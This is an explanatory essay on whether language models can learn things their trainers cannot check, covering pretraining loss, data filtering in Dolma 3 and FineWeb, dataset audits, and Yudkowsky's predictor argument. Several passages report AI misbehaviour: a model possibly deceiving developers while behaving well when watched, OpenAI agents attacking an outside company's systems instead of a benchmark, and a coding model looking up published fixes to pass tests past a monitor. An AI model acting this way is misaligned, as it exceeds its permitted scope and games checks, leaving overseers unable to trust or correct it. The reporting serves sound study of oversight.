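# Can AI systems learn things their trainers cannot check?

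## The argument, the counter-argument and the terms they use

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from more text than anyone could read. Some people who worry about AI argue that nobody therefore knows what a model has learned, and that some of it may be impossible to check. The usual reply is that people wrote the text, so a program that learns to reproduce it cannot know more than people do, which limits how much it could surprise us.

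Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, wrote his post *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) to rebut the reply. In a comment, he put it plainly: "We're just training AIs to imitate human text, right". Others hold this view, including Felin and Sako, who argue in *Does AI Prediction Scale to Decision Making?* that AI is "always backward-looking" because past data is its only raw material.

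Each claim seems almost obvious on its own. They conflict less than they appear to, and finding where they do conflict requires some terminology.

### How a language model learns

A model, in this sense, is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token. A token is a piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word. The probabilities the function gives for a text depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training means adjusting these numbers.

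Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model predicts the next token of a document, a separate program compares the prediction with the actual token, and the parameters shift slightly. The website If Anyone Builds It, a companion to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives an example in *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?* A doctor's report describes a patient who became confused and shaky on the third day in hospital, and the model has to predict the result of a blood test for ammonia. It gives 70 per cent to "elevated", 20 per cent to "normal" and 10 per cent to other words. The next word in the report is "normal".

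The training program now works out a penalty, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right word. Here that is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. Had the report read "elevated", the penalty would have been −ln 0.7, about 0.36. Every parameter then moves a minute distance in whichever direction would have made the penalty smaller. Over a whole dataset, pretraining pushes down the average of

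−log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t and the terms after the bar are the tokens before it. The formula contains no term for truth and none for medicine. Whatever the model picks up about ammonia, it picks up because doing so lowered the penalty.

Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) says that the model repeats this exercise trillions of times, and compares the researchers' role to that of a gardener watching a tomato plant grow.

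A model that has only been pretrained continues text, which is not the same as answering questions. The later stages of training, called post-training, turn it into something people can use. Developers show the model examples of good answers or have people rate its answers. Many also use reinforcement learning, which doesn't require examples to imitate. The model produces its own attempts, each attempt gets a score, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

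The source of a score matters a good deal. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) distinguishes scores based on human prejudgement from scores that come from the world. For example, an expert can read a cake recipe and say whether it looks promising, or someone can bake the cake and report whether it tasted good. An overseer is the person or program that does the judging, in training or in later tests.

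### Unreviewed, unstated, uncheckable

The dispute mixes up three questions: whether anyone has read the data, whether the fact is stated in the data, and whether overseers can find out if the claim is true.

Data is unreviewed if no person has read it. A fact is unstated in a training dataset if no single document asserts it, although several documents may imply it together. A claim is uncheckable for particular overseers if they cannot establish its truth with the tools they have. These three conditions do not always occur together.

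A model might learn a ferry captain's name from a scanned page of a 1920s local newspaper. Probably nobody at the company that trained the model has seen the page, so this is unreviewed data, but anyone who doubts the model's answer can look up the name there.

A new theorem is a different case, because it can be unstated and still highly checkable. Silver and Sutton recount that AlphaProof, a mathematics system from Google DeepMind, began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians. It generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proving system, software that can check a proof step by step. Nobody had written those further proofs down, but because software can check them, people can trust them without reading them all. The programmer Simon Willison noted another example in 2026, when OpenAI used an unreleased model to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem,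 a question about the equations of fluid flow that had carried a million-dollar prize since 2000. The problem was open, so no published document stated the answer. Live Science reported in "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026) that a computer has checked the proof.

Reading the training data does not determine whether trainers can check what a model learns from it. Someone could read every line of a country's railway timetables without noticing which two towns have the slowest connection, yet could confirm the answer from the timetables in a few minutes. A diary, on the other hand, may state what its author dreamed one night in 1931. A model could repeat that faithfully, but no overseer could verify that the author had that dream.

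A model's report on its own aims is hard to check. Suppose an overseer asks a model whether it would deceive its developers if it had something to gain, and it answers no. No document written before the model existed records the true answer. The overseer can watch what the model does, but a model that would deceive might behave just like one that would not while each expects to be watched. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that training could make models able to deceive and inclined to seek power, and that their opacity makes these traits hard to detect. He adds that this opacity also makes it hard to find definitive evidence that the danger is real. With present tools, overseers may therefore be unable to check some of these reports, whether they are true or false.

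Sometimes overseers lack only the time to check. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents (models that act on computers by themselves) was set to solve a coding benchmark but targeted an outside company's systems instead. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes written reasoning in which one agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope. There was evidence of the agents' intentions in plain words, but so much of it that the outside investigators had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents they described as often unreliable.

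### What it means for a model to know something

*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) finds that the field has no clear definition of what it means for a language model to "know" something, and proposes the philosophical notion of tacit knowledge as one way to define it. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) says that, under the most common definition, a model knows a fact if it correctly answers the matching question. A searchable list of capital cities would also meet that standard.

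In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained on a false claim would also use it in tasks that didn't ask about it directly. They further trained an existing model, Llama 3.3 70B, on 40,000 synthetic documents supporting the claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One claim was that cakes bake at 450 °F, when the usual figure is 350 °F. To test it, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about temperature safety in commercial bakeries, and roughly estimate a bakery's equipment budget, which depends on how fast ovens wear out. For most of the false claims they tried, the trained models' answers followed the false version even in these indirect tasks. Models altered by another technique, which edits a fact directly into the parameters, often reproduced one aspect of the claim but did not apply it to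 related questions.

In this report, "the model knows that p" means that p is true and that the model can use p across varied tasks, including tasks that never mention it, rather than only repeat it. The 450 °F model uses its information well enough, but the information is false, so the model believes the claim without knowing it. A system with no conscious experience could meet this definition, and a model can know something without reporting it. Information that a model uses internally but does not necessarily report is called latent knowledge.

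Philosophers may find this definition loose. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) adapts five philosophical accounts of knowledge to language models. The account closest to it counts a belief as knowledge if it supports correct and relevant predictions. In the paper's test case, a small Llama model answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. The model does not know that platypuses are mammals under a strict account, which allows no contradictions anywhere, but it does under the predictive account, because the belief supports correct predictions in most of the cases that come up.

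When the same researchers surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, 60 per cent of the philosophers disagreed with the predictive definition. The survey also asked whether today's language models know anything at all. Among the philosophers, 54 per cent said no and 11 per cent said yes, while the computer scientists split almost evenly. We can ask what a model can do with information its makers lack without settling these disagreements. Readers who object to the word "knows" can read it as "has usable information" throughout.

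### The unread-data argument

The worry about unread data breaks down into five premises.

- U1. No person reads more than a small part of the pretraining data. Software selects most of it.
- U2. Nobody chooses what the model learns from the data. An automatic procedure keeps whatever improves prediction.
- U3. Some of what improves prediction is unstated, and it may include things that the writers themselves did not know.
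- U4. Developers cannot read a model's knowledge off its parameters. They find out what it knows mostly by setting it tasks.
- U5. Overseers cannot check everything a model reports, and a model may have latent knowledge that it does not report.
- Conclusion: a model may know things that its makers never saw and cannot verify.

The argument depends less on U1 than the attention it gets in popular versions suggests. In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, the cognitive scientist Trott points out that the training data for some open models is known, ideally including the order in which it was used. He still says that we do not understand how or why such models work. Even if people read every page of the training data, U2 to U5 would be unchanged.

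Researchers' limited understanding of their models supports U4. They can look up the value of every parameter and record how every internal component responds to any prompt, which Quanta Magazine compares to having a perfect map of a brain with an electrode on each neuron, but these measurements do not amount to an explanation. Axios reports that laboratories therefore resort to testing a model much as they would test a person, by giving it a task and watching.

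Without U3, the argument supports only the conclusion that no one has a full inventory of what the model knows. The same is true of any large uncatalogued library, and few people worry about that. U3 adds the possibility that the model knows things no human knows. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, defends U3 in principle but concedes that the models of early 2025 did not seem to have reached that point.

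### The human-ceiling argument

The reply also takes five premises, if one builds it from the people who have argued for it with some care.

- H1. A pretrained model learns from a finite record that people made. The record stops at some date and leaves out most facts about the world.
- H2. The model's outputs are a function of that record. It learns the patterns there and continues them.
- H3. Continuing patterns cannot produce knowledge well beyond the record. That takes new observations, or a theory that runs against the existing data.
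- H4. Extra thinking time cannot supply a fact that the model never learned.
- H5. Human raters reward only what they can recognise as good, so their ratings do not lift the limit.
- Conclusion: a model can know only what its human data contains, and therefore no more than humans know.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) states H1 in set notation, with the facts in the training data, K_train, as a proper subset of the facts about the world, K_world, which keeps growing. H2 and H3 are central to Felin and Sako's case. Their example of going against the data is Airbnb. Investors saw no evidence that strangers would trust each other enough to rent out private homes, but the founders continued anyway and then ran the experiments that produced the evidence. Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, likewise reject the claim that AI can generate genuinely new knowledge.

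*The Novelty Horizon, H_N* (Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua, 2026) gives the most formal version of the argument. It describes a model's limits by the latest date in its training data, the range of cases the data covers, and the correlations the model learned from them. A task lies beyond the model's "novelty horizon" if it concerns events after that date, needs causal reasoning that the correlations do not encode, or falls outside the convex hull of the cases. For points on a sheet of paper, the convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them all. Anything inside the hull is a blend of known cases. On this account, a model cannot handle tasks that fall outside it.

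*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) supports H4 with tests of five open models on a very large set of facts in two languages, one of them Arabic. The models used up to twice as much reasoning on facts they did not know as on facts they did, and reasoning raised the share of known facts by only a few percentage points.

Some defenders of H5 do not believe the conclusion, at least not as a permanent truth about AI. Silver and Sutton hold that new theorems and scientific breakthroughs lie outside existing human data, and that relying on human judgement limits performance because a system cannot discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. They propose training systems on feedback from the world instead. *Human, All Too Human*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that teaching an AI everything people know might bring it to human level, but that anything fundamentally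 new requires exploration and feedback from reality. These writers attribute the limit to one method of training and think other methods can avoid it, whereas Felin and Sako think it applies to AI prediction as such.

Two words in the conclusion are ambiguous. "Contains" may cover only what the documents state, or also everything they jointly imply, which is far more. "Humans" may mean any one person or everyone put together. A model that had merely absorbed the contents of several thousand specialist libraries would know more than any living person without contradicting the human-ceiling argument.

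Someone can also accept much of both arguments, granting that nobody knows what a given model has learned but still thinking that all of it is in a human document somewhere, like the ferry captain's name. The real conflict is between U3 and H3, over how far a model can get by working out what existing data implies. A reply to *Human, All Too Human* takes the U3 side, arguing that with enough computing power and better training methods, AI should in every field get at least somewhat past anything people have concluded from the available data before it needs new data.

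## How training data is chosen and how little of it people read

Anyone can check U1, the premise that no person reads more than a small part of the pretraining data, because a few developers publish their data and explain how they selected it. One of them is the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory. Its report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how Ai2 made Dolma 3, a dataset of 5.9 trillion tokens, about three-quarters of which come from ordinary web pages. Ai2 kept roughly one in eighty of the pages it started with.

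| Stage | What a document needs in order to stay | Web documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl | A crawler found the page and copied it | 252.6 billion |
| Rules and language filter | It contains English and passes rules on length, symbols, repetition and spam | 38.8 billion |
| Exact duplicates | No identical copy is already in the set | 12.8 billion |
| Near duplicates | No more recent page is almost the same | 9.8 billion |
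| Repeated passages | Some text is left once repeated passages are gone | 9.7 billion |
| Quality scores and mixing | Its topic and score earn it a place | 3.15 billion |

At all of these stages, people write the rules, pick the tools and look at samples of the output, but they don't read individual pages to decide whether to include them.

### How the software decides

The raw pages come from Common Crawl, a public archive of website snapshots that began in 2007. The archive contains the pages that its crawler, a program that visits websites and saves copies, happened to reach. People then choose another program to strip away the layout code and keep the text. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) built a similar open dataset of 15 trillion tokens, described in *The FineWeb Datasets*. They chose their extraction program partly by looking at its output, then trained small models to confirm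 that its text worked better than the archive's own plain-text version.

Ai2 next applies rules that drop pages from a blocklist of spam and adult sites, pages that are too short or too long, and pages with too many symbols or too much repetition. A small classifier called fastText identifies the language. FineWeb's documentation shows how such cut-offs are chosen. Penedo and colleagues computed more than fifty statistics on a better and a worse version of one old crawl, compared the histograms, and proposed sixteen cut-offs. They tested these by training small models on the filtered text and kept the three that raised test scores most. One of the three removes any page on which 12 per cent or fewer of the lines end in punctuation, which would exclude many poems.

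Removing duplicates takes some mathematics, because nobody can compare billions of pages with each other directly. FineWeb's program breaks each page into overlapping runs of five words and computes 112 numerical fingerprints from them, arranged in 14 groups of eight. Two pages count as duplicates if all eight fingerprints match in at least one group. If s is the share of five-word runs that two pages have in common, each fingerprint matches with probability s, so the program catches the pair with probability

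1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴.

Two pages with a similarity of 0.75 have about a 77 per cent chance of being flagged as duplicates, and at 0.5 the chance is only about 5 per cent. FineWeb keeps a random page from each cluster of duplicates, while Ai2 keeps the most recent one.

Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96 of their snapshots at once, which deleted up to 90 per cent of the oldest ones. The resulting models were disappointing. So they took a snapshot from 2013 and trained one model on the tenth of its text that had survived and another on text that had been removed. The model trained on the removed text was better. When the researchers looked at the surviving pages, they found more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords than in the discarded text, presumably because good pages are copied more often than junk. They then switched to removing duplicates within each snapshot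 separately.

A classifier then scores the remaining text for "quality", meaning how closely it resembles a set of good examples. In *Olmo 3*, the good examples are four collections of questions, answers and chats, with much of the text written by chatbots, and the bad examples are a random sample of filtered web text. DCLM-Baseline, an earlier open dataset, keeps only the top 10 per cent by such a classifier's score, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026).

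For a stricter version of FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 model rate 460,000 pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. They trained a small classifier on most of those ratings and tested it on the remaining 50,000, counting it as right when it agreed with Llama 3. It got an F1 score of 82 per cent, which combines the share of its picks that were right with the share of good pages it found. Scoring all 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip, and only 1.3 trillion tokens passed. A small model trained on those tokens answered 57 per cent of a set of school science questions correctly, against 46 per cent for one trained on ordinary FineWeb. As a side effect, the filtered text contained more education and history and less business, film and travel.

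Finally, mixing sets how much of each kind of text the model is trained on. Ai2 sorted its web pages into 24 topics and 20 quality levels. To set the topic proportions, it trained many tiny models on different blends, fitted a statistical model to their results, and chose the blend expected to produce the model that best predicts the answers to its test tasks. The shares of science and software rose a lot. Computer code went from 137 billion tokens in the pool to 409 billion in the mix, because some of it is repeated several times.

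Developers choose training data carefully and constantly check their choices against results. But they select documents for usefulness in training, and no stage of the selection tests whether a document is true.

### How long it would take to read

FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens are about 11.25 trillion words. One person reading 240 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 390,000 years to read them.

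Newer datasets are larger. The *synthetic pretraining tracker*, an online table of what developers report, runs to February 2026. Its biggest entry is Meta's Llama 4 Scout (April 2025), at about 40 trillion tokens. By the same arithmetic, reading that much would take one person a little over a million working years, or ten thousand full-time readers about a century. Meta counts images and video in that total, but the totals for other recent models are close. Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, a language model released in June 2026, used more than 35 trillion tokens, which would take one person over 900,000 working years to read.

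These figures are rough because developers count text again when the model sees it twice, and token length varies. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion training tokens, which would be more than 15 trillion under other models' ways of splitting text. Even an error of a half would not change the conclusion that people read very little of the training data. Just glancing at each of Ai2's original 252.6 billion web documents for one second would take about 35,000 working years.

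### What people do look at

People do inspect some of the material. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) lists the company's manual tasks in pretraining: finding the ways filters fail, checking their precision, auditing the most influential kinds of source, and labelling examples to train classifiers. When Ai2 prepared 238 million academic PDFs, human annotators worked out which types of document people never meant to publish, such as bank statements, and which personal details to look for. Two language models then applied the resulting scheme, one to the first page of each document and the other to its first 5,000 characters.

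Post-training uses far less text, and people write or rate a larger share of it, but software now does much of the work of choosing and preparing this data too. To teach its model programming, Microsoft AI started from 102 million proposed code changes on GitHub. It kept those that came with tests and a description of the fault, and an AI agent tried to build a working copy of each project. A change became a training task only if the tests passed with the original programmer's fix and failed without it. That left 265,617 tasks, and an agent rewrote the descriptions that were too vague.

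The same company drew more than five million science and mathematics problems from textbooks, papers, forums and vendors. Some of the answer keys are wrong. When the company's strongest AI solver rarely agrees with a key, another AI system compares the two answers without being told which is which. If it picks the solver's answer, the company removes the problem, so a model's judgement overrules the human answer key and no person need be involved.

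The model also writes most of what it learns from at this stage. In reinforcement learning, it makes up to 128 attempts at a problem. Microsoft AI started its model with no examples of step-by-step reasoning, so the model learned from its own reasoning. The company later trained the model again on text from the model's earlier run. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, from December 2026, describes a research agent trained entirely in simulated search environments, with software generating the tasks.

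A language model at Microsoft AI monitored the coding attempts and flagged suspicious ones for people to review. The reviewers found, among other tricks, that the model making the attempts could search the internet for the published fix instead of working it out. This is a sensible way to use reviewers' limited time, but they see only what the monitor flags.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders know much less about the training data of most commercial models than about Olmo's. Penedo and colleagues noted in 2024 that developers often treat how they select data as a trade secret, even when they release the model. Microsoft AI's 2026 report is fairly detailed about methods. It gives the amount of pretraining text (30 trillion tokens, then another 3.55 trillion with more science and code), the broad types of source, and the cutoff date for each type. Microsoft AI withholds the full list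 of datasets and suppliers, citing privacy, legal, safety and competitive reasons.

*Motif 3* lists the public Nvidia datasets that make up about 70 per cent of its corpus and notes that the list is incomplete. Reusing datasets makes sense because selecting data is expensive, but a developer that does so may rely on millions of filtering decisions that nobody on its staff made.

Developers also differ on whether to pretrain on text that models wrote. Microsoft AI does not, and it tries to remove such text from its sources. When it uses a language model to clean a page, the model may only keep or delete text. The American company Arcee, by contrast, used more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for its Trinity Large model, VentureBeat reported. According to the tracker, that model was pretrained on 17 trillion tokens in total. H1's "finite record that people made" no longer quite describes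 the training data of models like this one, although the synthetic text ultimately derives from human writing.

### What audits have found

Two audits became well known because they found things in released datasets that the makers hadn't put there on purpose.

C4 is a web dataset that Google researchers made in 2019 using simple rules, one of which discarded any page containing a word from a list of "bad words". In 2021, Jesse Dodge and colleagues found that it contained a lot of text from patents and US military websites, some of it machine-translated, as well as questions from tests used to evaluate models. They also found that the word list had removed text by and about minorities at a higher rate than other text. Nobody had intended this, and reading the remaining pages would not have revealed it.

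Later developers worked on some of these problems. Microsoft AI excludes pages from sites that host test sets from its training data and searches all its sources for close copies of test questions. It concedes that this filtering is imperfect, so it also keeps private tests.

LAION-5B, which developers used to train image generators, is a list of more than five billion links to images, with captions. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 entries that he suspected led to child sexual abuse material. Outside organisations confirmed about a thousand. LAION, the German non-profit behind the dataset, had already used a classifier to score the images for unsafe content. Thiel relied heavily on matching images against child-protection organisations' fingerprints of known abuse material, so he didn't have to view them. LAION withdrew the dataset and in August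 2024 released a new version without 2,236 links that matched lists of known abuse material. The withdrawal did not affect models already trained on the old version.

### Why small remainders matter

A share as small as three thousand entries in five billion is sometimes too little to teach a model anything general, but a model can learn a surprising amount from a small remainder. The standard example is GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

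OpenAI removed pages in other languages from GPT-2's training data, but some French remained inside pages correctly classed as English. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives an example in which an English speaker says he isn't the cleverest man in the world, then adds in French that he is no fool. The original GPT-2 report put the French at about 10 megabytes in a dataset of 40 gigabytes, or one part in 4,000. The model could still translate between French and English, badly but far better than chance.

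The language filter classified whole documents, and it correctly labelled these as English. A stricter filter that deleted every page with a foreign phrase would have removed a lot of good English and very little French. Rathi and Radford therefore filter individual tokens, but they warn that a capable model might learn a subject from only a few examples that the filter has mislabelled.

The size of modern datasets makes this harder, because a remainder that is a tiny share of the data can still be a lot of text. One part in 4,000 of a 15-trillion-token dataset is 3.75 billion tokens, which would take our full-time reader almost a century to read.

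A model does not necessarily learn a whole subject from a trace of it in the training data. GPT-2's French was poor, even though French shares much of its vocabulary and structure with English, which must have helped.

### Does sampling count as review?

People who build datasets could fairly object to the word "unread", because software has processed every document, people have looked at samples, and small training runs have tested each step. We consider medicine checked even though the factory doesn't test every pill. This kind of review worked when FineWeb had trouble with duplicates. Test scores led its builders to suspect a problem, and they found the cause by looking at some of the pages.

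I think this reply is right about some properties of the data. Sampling gives good estimates of anything common, such as the share of pages in English, the mix of topics, or how often the quality filter makes a mistake. Software can do better when given an exact target. It can confirm that no two documents are identical, or list every page that contains a given sentence. Classifiers can remove most of the material on a chosen subject, though filters meant to exclude everything after a certain date have let later facts through.

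Random sampling is much less effective at finding rare content. If a fraction p of the documents is bad, a random sample of n documents contains no bad ones with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. That probability is 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, so someone who reads 10,000 random documents and finds nothing wrong can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 0.03 per cent are bad. In Dolma 3's 3.15 billion web documents, 0.03 per cent is about 945,000 documents. A random sample of 10,000 entries from LAION-5B would have had roughly a one in 180 chance of including any that Thiel flagged. He found them because he had lists of known images to match against, and no such list exists for a kind of content that nobody has thought of yet.

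Reading more of the training data would not necessarily reveal facts it leaves unstated, because quality filters and human readers both assess one document at a time. A model can also learn things that inspectors did not see in the training examples they approved.

Open data does let researchers trace a behaviour back to its source once they have noticed it. In September 2026 Ai2 described how the company Goodfire had traced unwanted behaviour in a model to individual post-training examples. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* reports a similar search through training data for the sources of social reasoning, the ability to work out what people think and want. Writing with a lot of dialogue between people had an outsized influence. A filter could easily have measured the amount of dialogue in the data, but researchers needed a trained model to find out that it helped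 with social reasoning.

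## Why predicting human writing can teach more than the writers knew

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, but the penalty that training reduces does not limit the model to those people's level of ability.

### The lowest possible penalty

Take a single gap in a document and call everything before it the context. Imagine that we could collect a huge number of texts with this same context and count how often each word comes next. Call these true frequencies p, and call the model's probabilities q. The model's average penalty, or expected loss, is the sum over all words w of p(w) times −log q(w). Since −log q(w) equals −log p(w) + log(p(w)/q(w)), it splits into two parts:

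expected loss = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

H(p) is the entropy of the next word, which measures how unpredictable the word is to anyone who has only the context. KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true frequencies. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) sets out this split for language models. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) notes that the loss is lowest when the model's distribution equals the true one. The loss then equals the entropy.

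In the earlier hospital example, the model gave 70 per cent to "elevated", 20 per cent to "normal" and 10 per cent to everything else. Suppose the true frequencies after such a case history are 50, 40 and 10 per cent. If we count "everything else" as one outcome, the entropy is 0.94 and the divergence is 0.11, so the model's expected loss is 1.05. Better training can remove the divergence, which would lower the loss to 0.94 but no further.

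Neither number depends on how well the doctor can guess ammonia levels, because the doctor copied the result from the laboratory. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) describes the entropy term as uncertainty about information missing from the input, which remains even with a perfect model. Until a model reaches that limit, it can lower its penalty by making better use of the evidence. If the first two days of a case history contain a sign of high ammonia that no doctor has noticed, a model that uses it will get a lower penalty than one that doesn't.

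Arora and Goyal also quote a formula that other researchers fitted to real training runs of a family of models called Chinchilla. With N parameters and D tokens of training data, the expected loss is about

1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

The 1.61 is an estimate of the entropy of text. It matches the penalty for "normal" in the hospital example only by coincidence. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the other two terms add up to about 0.25. Arora and Goyal argue that this small excess is where a model's misunderstandings are. They use a test sentence in which councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. Every reader knows that "they" means the councilmen, so the entropy of the answer is zero. A model that gives equal probability to councilmen and demonstrators has a loss of log 2, about 0.69, all of which is avoidable.

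They add that nobody can calculate from the text alone how much of a model's loss is entropy and how much is the model's error. We know the split for the councilmen example because people find the question easy. We don't know it for the blood test, so developers can't tell from the loss how much the prediction could still improve.

### Writing something down is easier than predicting it

Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* gives examples of text that is harder to predict than to write. Scientists write the results section of a paper after running the experiment, which they ran because they couldn't foresee the results. An author may polish a passage for days, while the model has to predict each token in a small, fixed number of steps. Someone asked for random words can say "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo" without effort. A mind that had read everything this person ever posted,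 and could give "mongo" a 20 per cent chance in advance, would have to be far more capable than the speaker.

He treats human error the same way. A model learns to predict which mistakes a writer will make, but it need not be prone to them itself. He compares the model to an actress who knows someone well enough to imitate their mistakes on stage.

If Anyone Builds It has a fuller example. In the late 1500s the astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets night after night. He never found the laws behind them, but Johannes Kepler later used the records to work out that planets move in ellipses. Imagine an AI that learns only from texts written up to 1601 and has to predict each position of Mars in Brahe's journal. Mars usually drifts one way against the stars, but sometimes it appears to move backwards for a while. The better the model predicts these reversals, the lower its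 penalty, so training would strengthen any part of it that helped to work out how planets move. Brahe couldn't have made those predictions himself and didn't need to, because he could write down what he saw.

It's a good example because nobody else in 1601 knew the law either, so the model would have learned something that no astronomer knew, not just something one writer didn't. Kepler's success also shows that the records contained enough information for a person to find the pattern.

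*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a 2026 newsletter post, gives a medical example. Doctors write case histories of a new disease that they don't understand. In one, a bat farmer comes in with a cough and later develops a fever. A crude model predicts "fever" because the word often appears near "cough". To predict the course of many cases accurately, a model would need something closer to a theory of the disease.

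The process that generates internet text includes the entire universe that people interact with, as *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* points out, so the general point doesn't depend on comparing the model with a human mind. For example, the web contains many games between copies of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player. People put those games online, but a model would have to play chess at Stockfish's level to predict the moves well. The post adds that a given model may be unable to learn this, and claims only that human authorship of the text doesn't rule it out.

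People are rather bad at the training task. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people guess the next token of random web text, 18,530 guesses in all. They got 29 per cent right, against 56 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-3. A model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant, and seven people who practised for about five hours still scored about average. Tokens are awkward units for people to guess, and the gap narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only whole words.

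This is weaker evidence than it sounds. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that the models may win because they store more general knowledge than a person does, and that a good next-token predictor may still be poor at planning. A model can beat people at predicting tokens and still be worse than them at almost everything else. That 125-million-parameter model, for example, would not have been a reliable source of medical advice.

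### What training actually finds

The argument so far concerns what training rewards, which a model may not learn to do. One of Yudkowsky's own examples illustrates this. He supposes that somewhere on the internet there is a list of products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Anyone can make such a list by multiplying primes. But to predict the factors, a model would have to factor each product, and nobody knows a practical way to do that for very large numbers on an ordinary computer. Yudkowsky didn't expect a GPT to succeed with primes of significant size.

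O'Donoghue, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tried something close to this in *Semiprime Factorization with Discrete Diffusion and Beam Search*. They trained networks only on products of two primes and their factors. The networks were diffusion models, which fill in the whole answer at once and then revise it repeatedly. With factors of up to 15 binary digits (numbers below 32,768), a network factored 87.6 per cent of products it had never seen, after 16,384 rounds of revision on each. Dividing by each odd number in turn would have factored all of them, with at most 16,384 divisions each. With factors of up to 20 binary digits the success rate fell to 8.3 per cent, and at 34 digits a much larger network factored none of 1,024 products.

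In the paper's headline result, the large network helped to factor a 68-digit binary number. It succeeded once in 15,523 attempts, and a separate program had to fill in the last digits of the factor. Random guesses of roughly the right size would have succeeded 0.62 times on average. Each extra binary digit in the factors roughly doubled the training needed. If that trend continued, 40 more digits would take about a trillion times as much training. O'Donoghue and colleagues conclude that the networks learned something like brute-force search and found no efficient method.

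Every example in that dataset rewarded factoring, so a reward is not enough for a network to learn a skill. But factoring is unusually hard to learn gradually, because changing one digit of the product changes the factors completely. The researchers contrast this with language, where structure is local and reusable. Predicting the position of Mars seems more like language, since the planet's position tomorrow is close to its position today and a slightly better idea of its orbit gives slightly better predictions.

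Even then, a model might get a fairly low penalty by using rules of thumb, without ever learning that the orbit is an ellipse. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes in a note that language models trained on orbits have failed to apply Newton's mechanics. Lowry-Duda (2025), in *Studying number theory with deep learning*, found a network relying on a rule of thumb and identified the rule. He trained small models to predict whether a number is squarefree (not divisible by any square larger than 1). Always answering yes is right 60.8 per cent of the time. His models were given only the remainders after dividing the number by each of the first hundred primes, and reached 70.6 per cent accuracy.

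He first suspected that the models were reconstructing the number in some clever way. Then he found that the remainders on division by 2 and 3 alone were enough for 70.1 per cent accuracy. About 81 per cent of odd numbers are squarefree but only 41 per cent of even ones, so a model can do well by relying mainly on whether a number is odd. The models had learned to predict the answer without learning to compute it. When he asked for the Möbius function, which also depends on whether a squarefree number has an even or an odd number of prime factors, the models did no better than chance on that part.

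Pozdnyakov (2026), in *On (not) learning the Möbius function*, has since proved that a standard type of network and training procedure will almost certainly fail at this task once the numbers are long enough, unless training resources grow faster than any polynomial. The proof covers only certain encodings of the numbers and doesn't cover the transformers behind today's language models, though he expects them to fail too.

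Lowry-Duda's result also slightly supports the unread-data argument. He writes that it wasn't initially obvious that two remainders would be enough, so the network had picked up a true regularity that its trainer hadn't noticed. He found this regularity by running further experiments on the network, then confirmed it with ordinary mathematics.

### The objections to Yudkowsky's post

Many commenters on Yudkowsky's post accept its conclusion but dispute the reasoning, mainly his claim that it is "naked mathematical truth" that GPTs train on a harder task than being an actual human. One commenter replied that human brains also constantly try to predict their sensory input, and that the difficulty of this task has no upper limit either. For example, the physicists who discovered the Higgs boson had to model what their detectors would register after enormous numbers of particle collisions. If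 both tasks are unlimited, we can't tell which system will be more capable by comparing their difficulty. We would have to look at how each system works and what resources it has.

The same commenter thinks that limited resources undermine several of the examples. A model with finite capacity would gain almost nothing by working out why someone said "mongo", so training would use that capacity for something more useful. The simplest way to predict a systematic human mistake is often to reproduce the process that led to it, in which case the actress really would be making the mistake.

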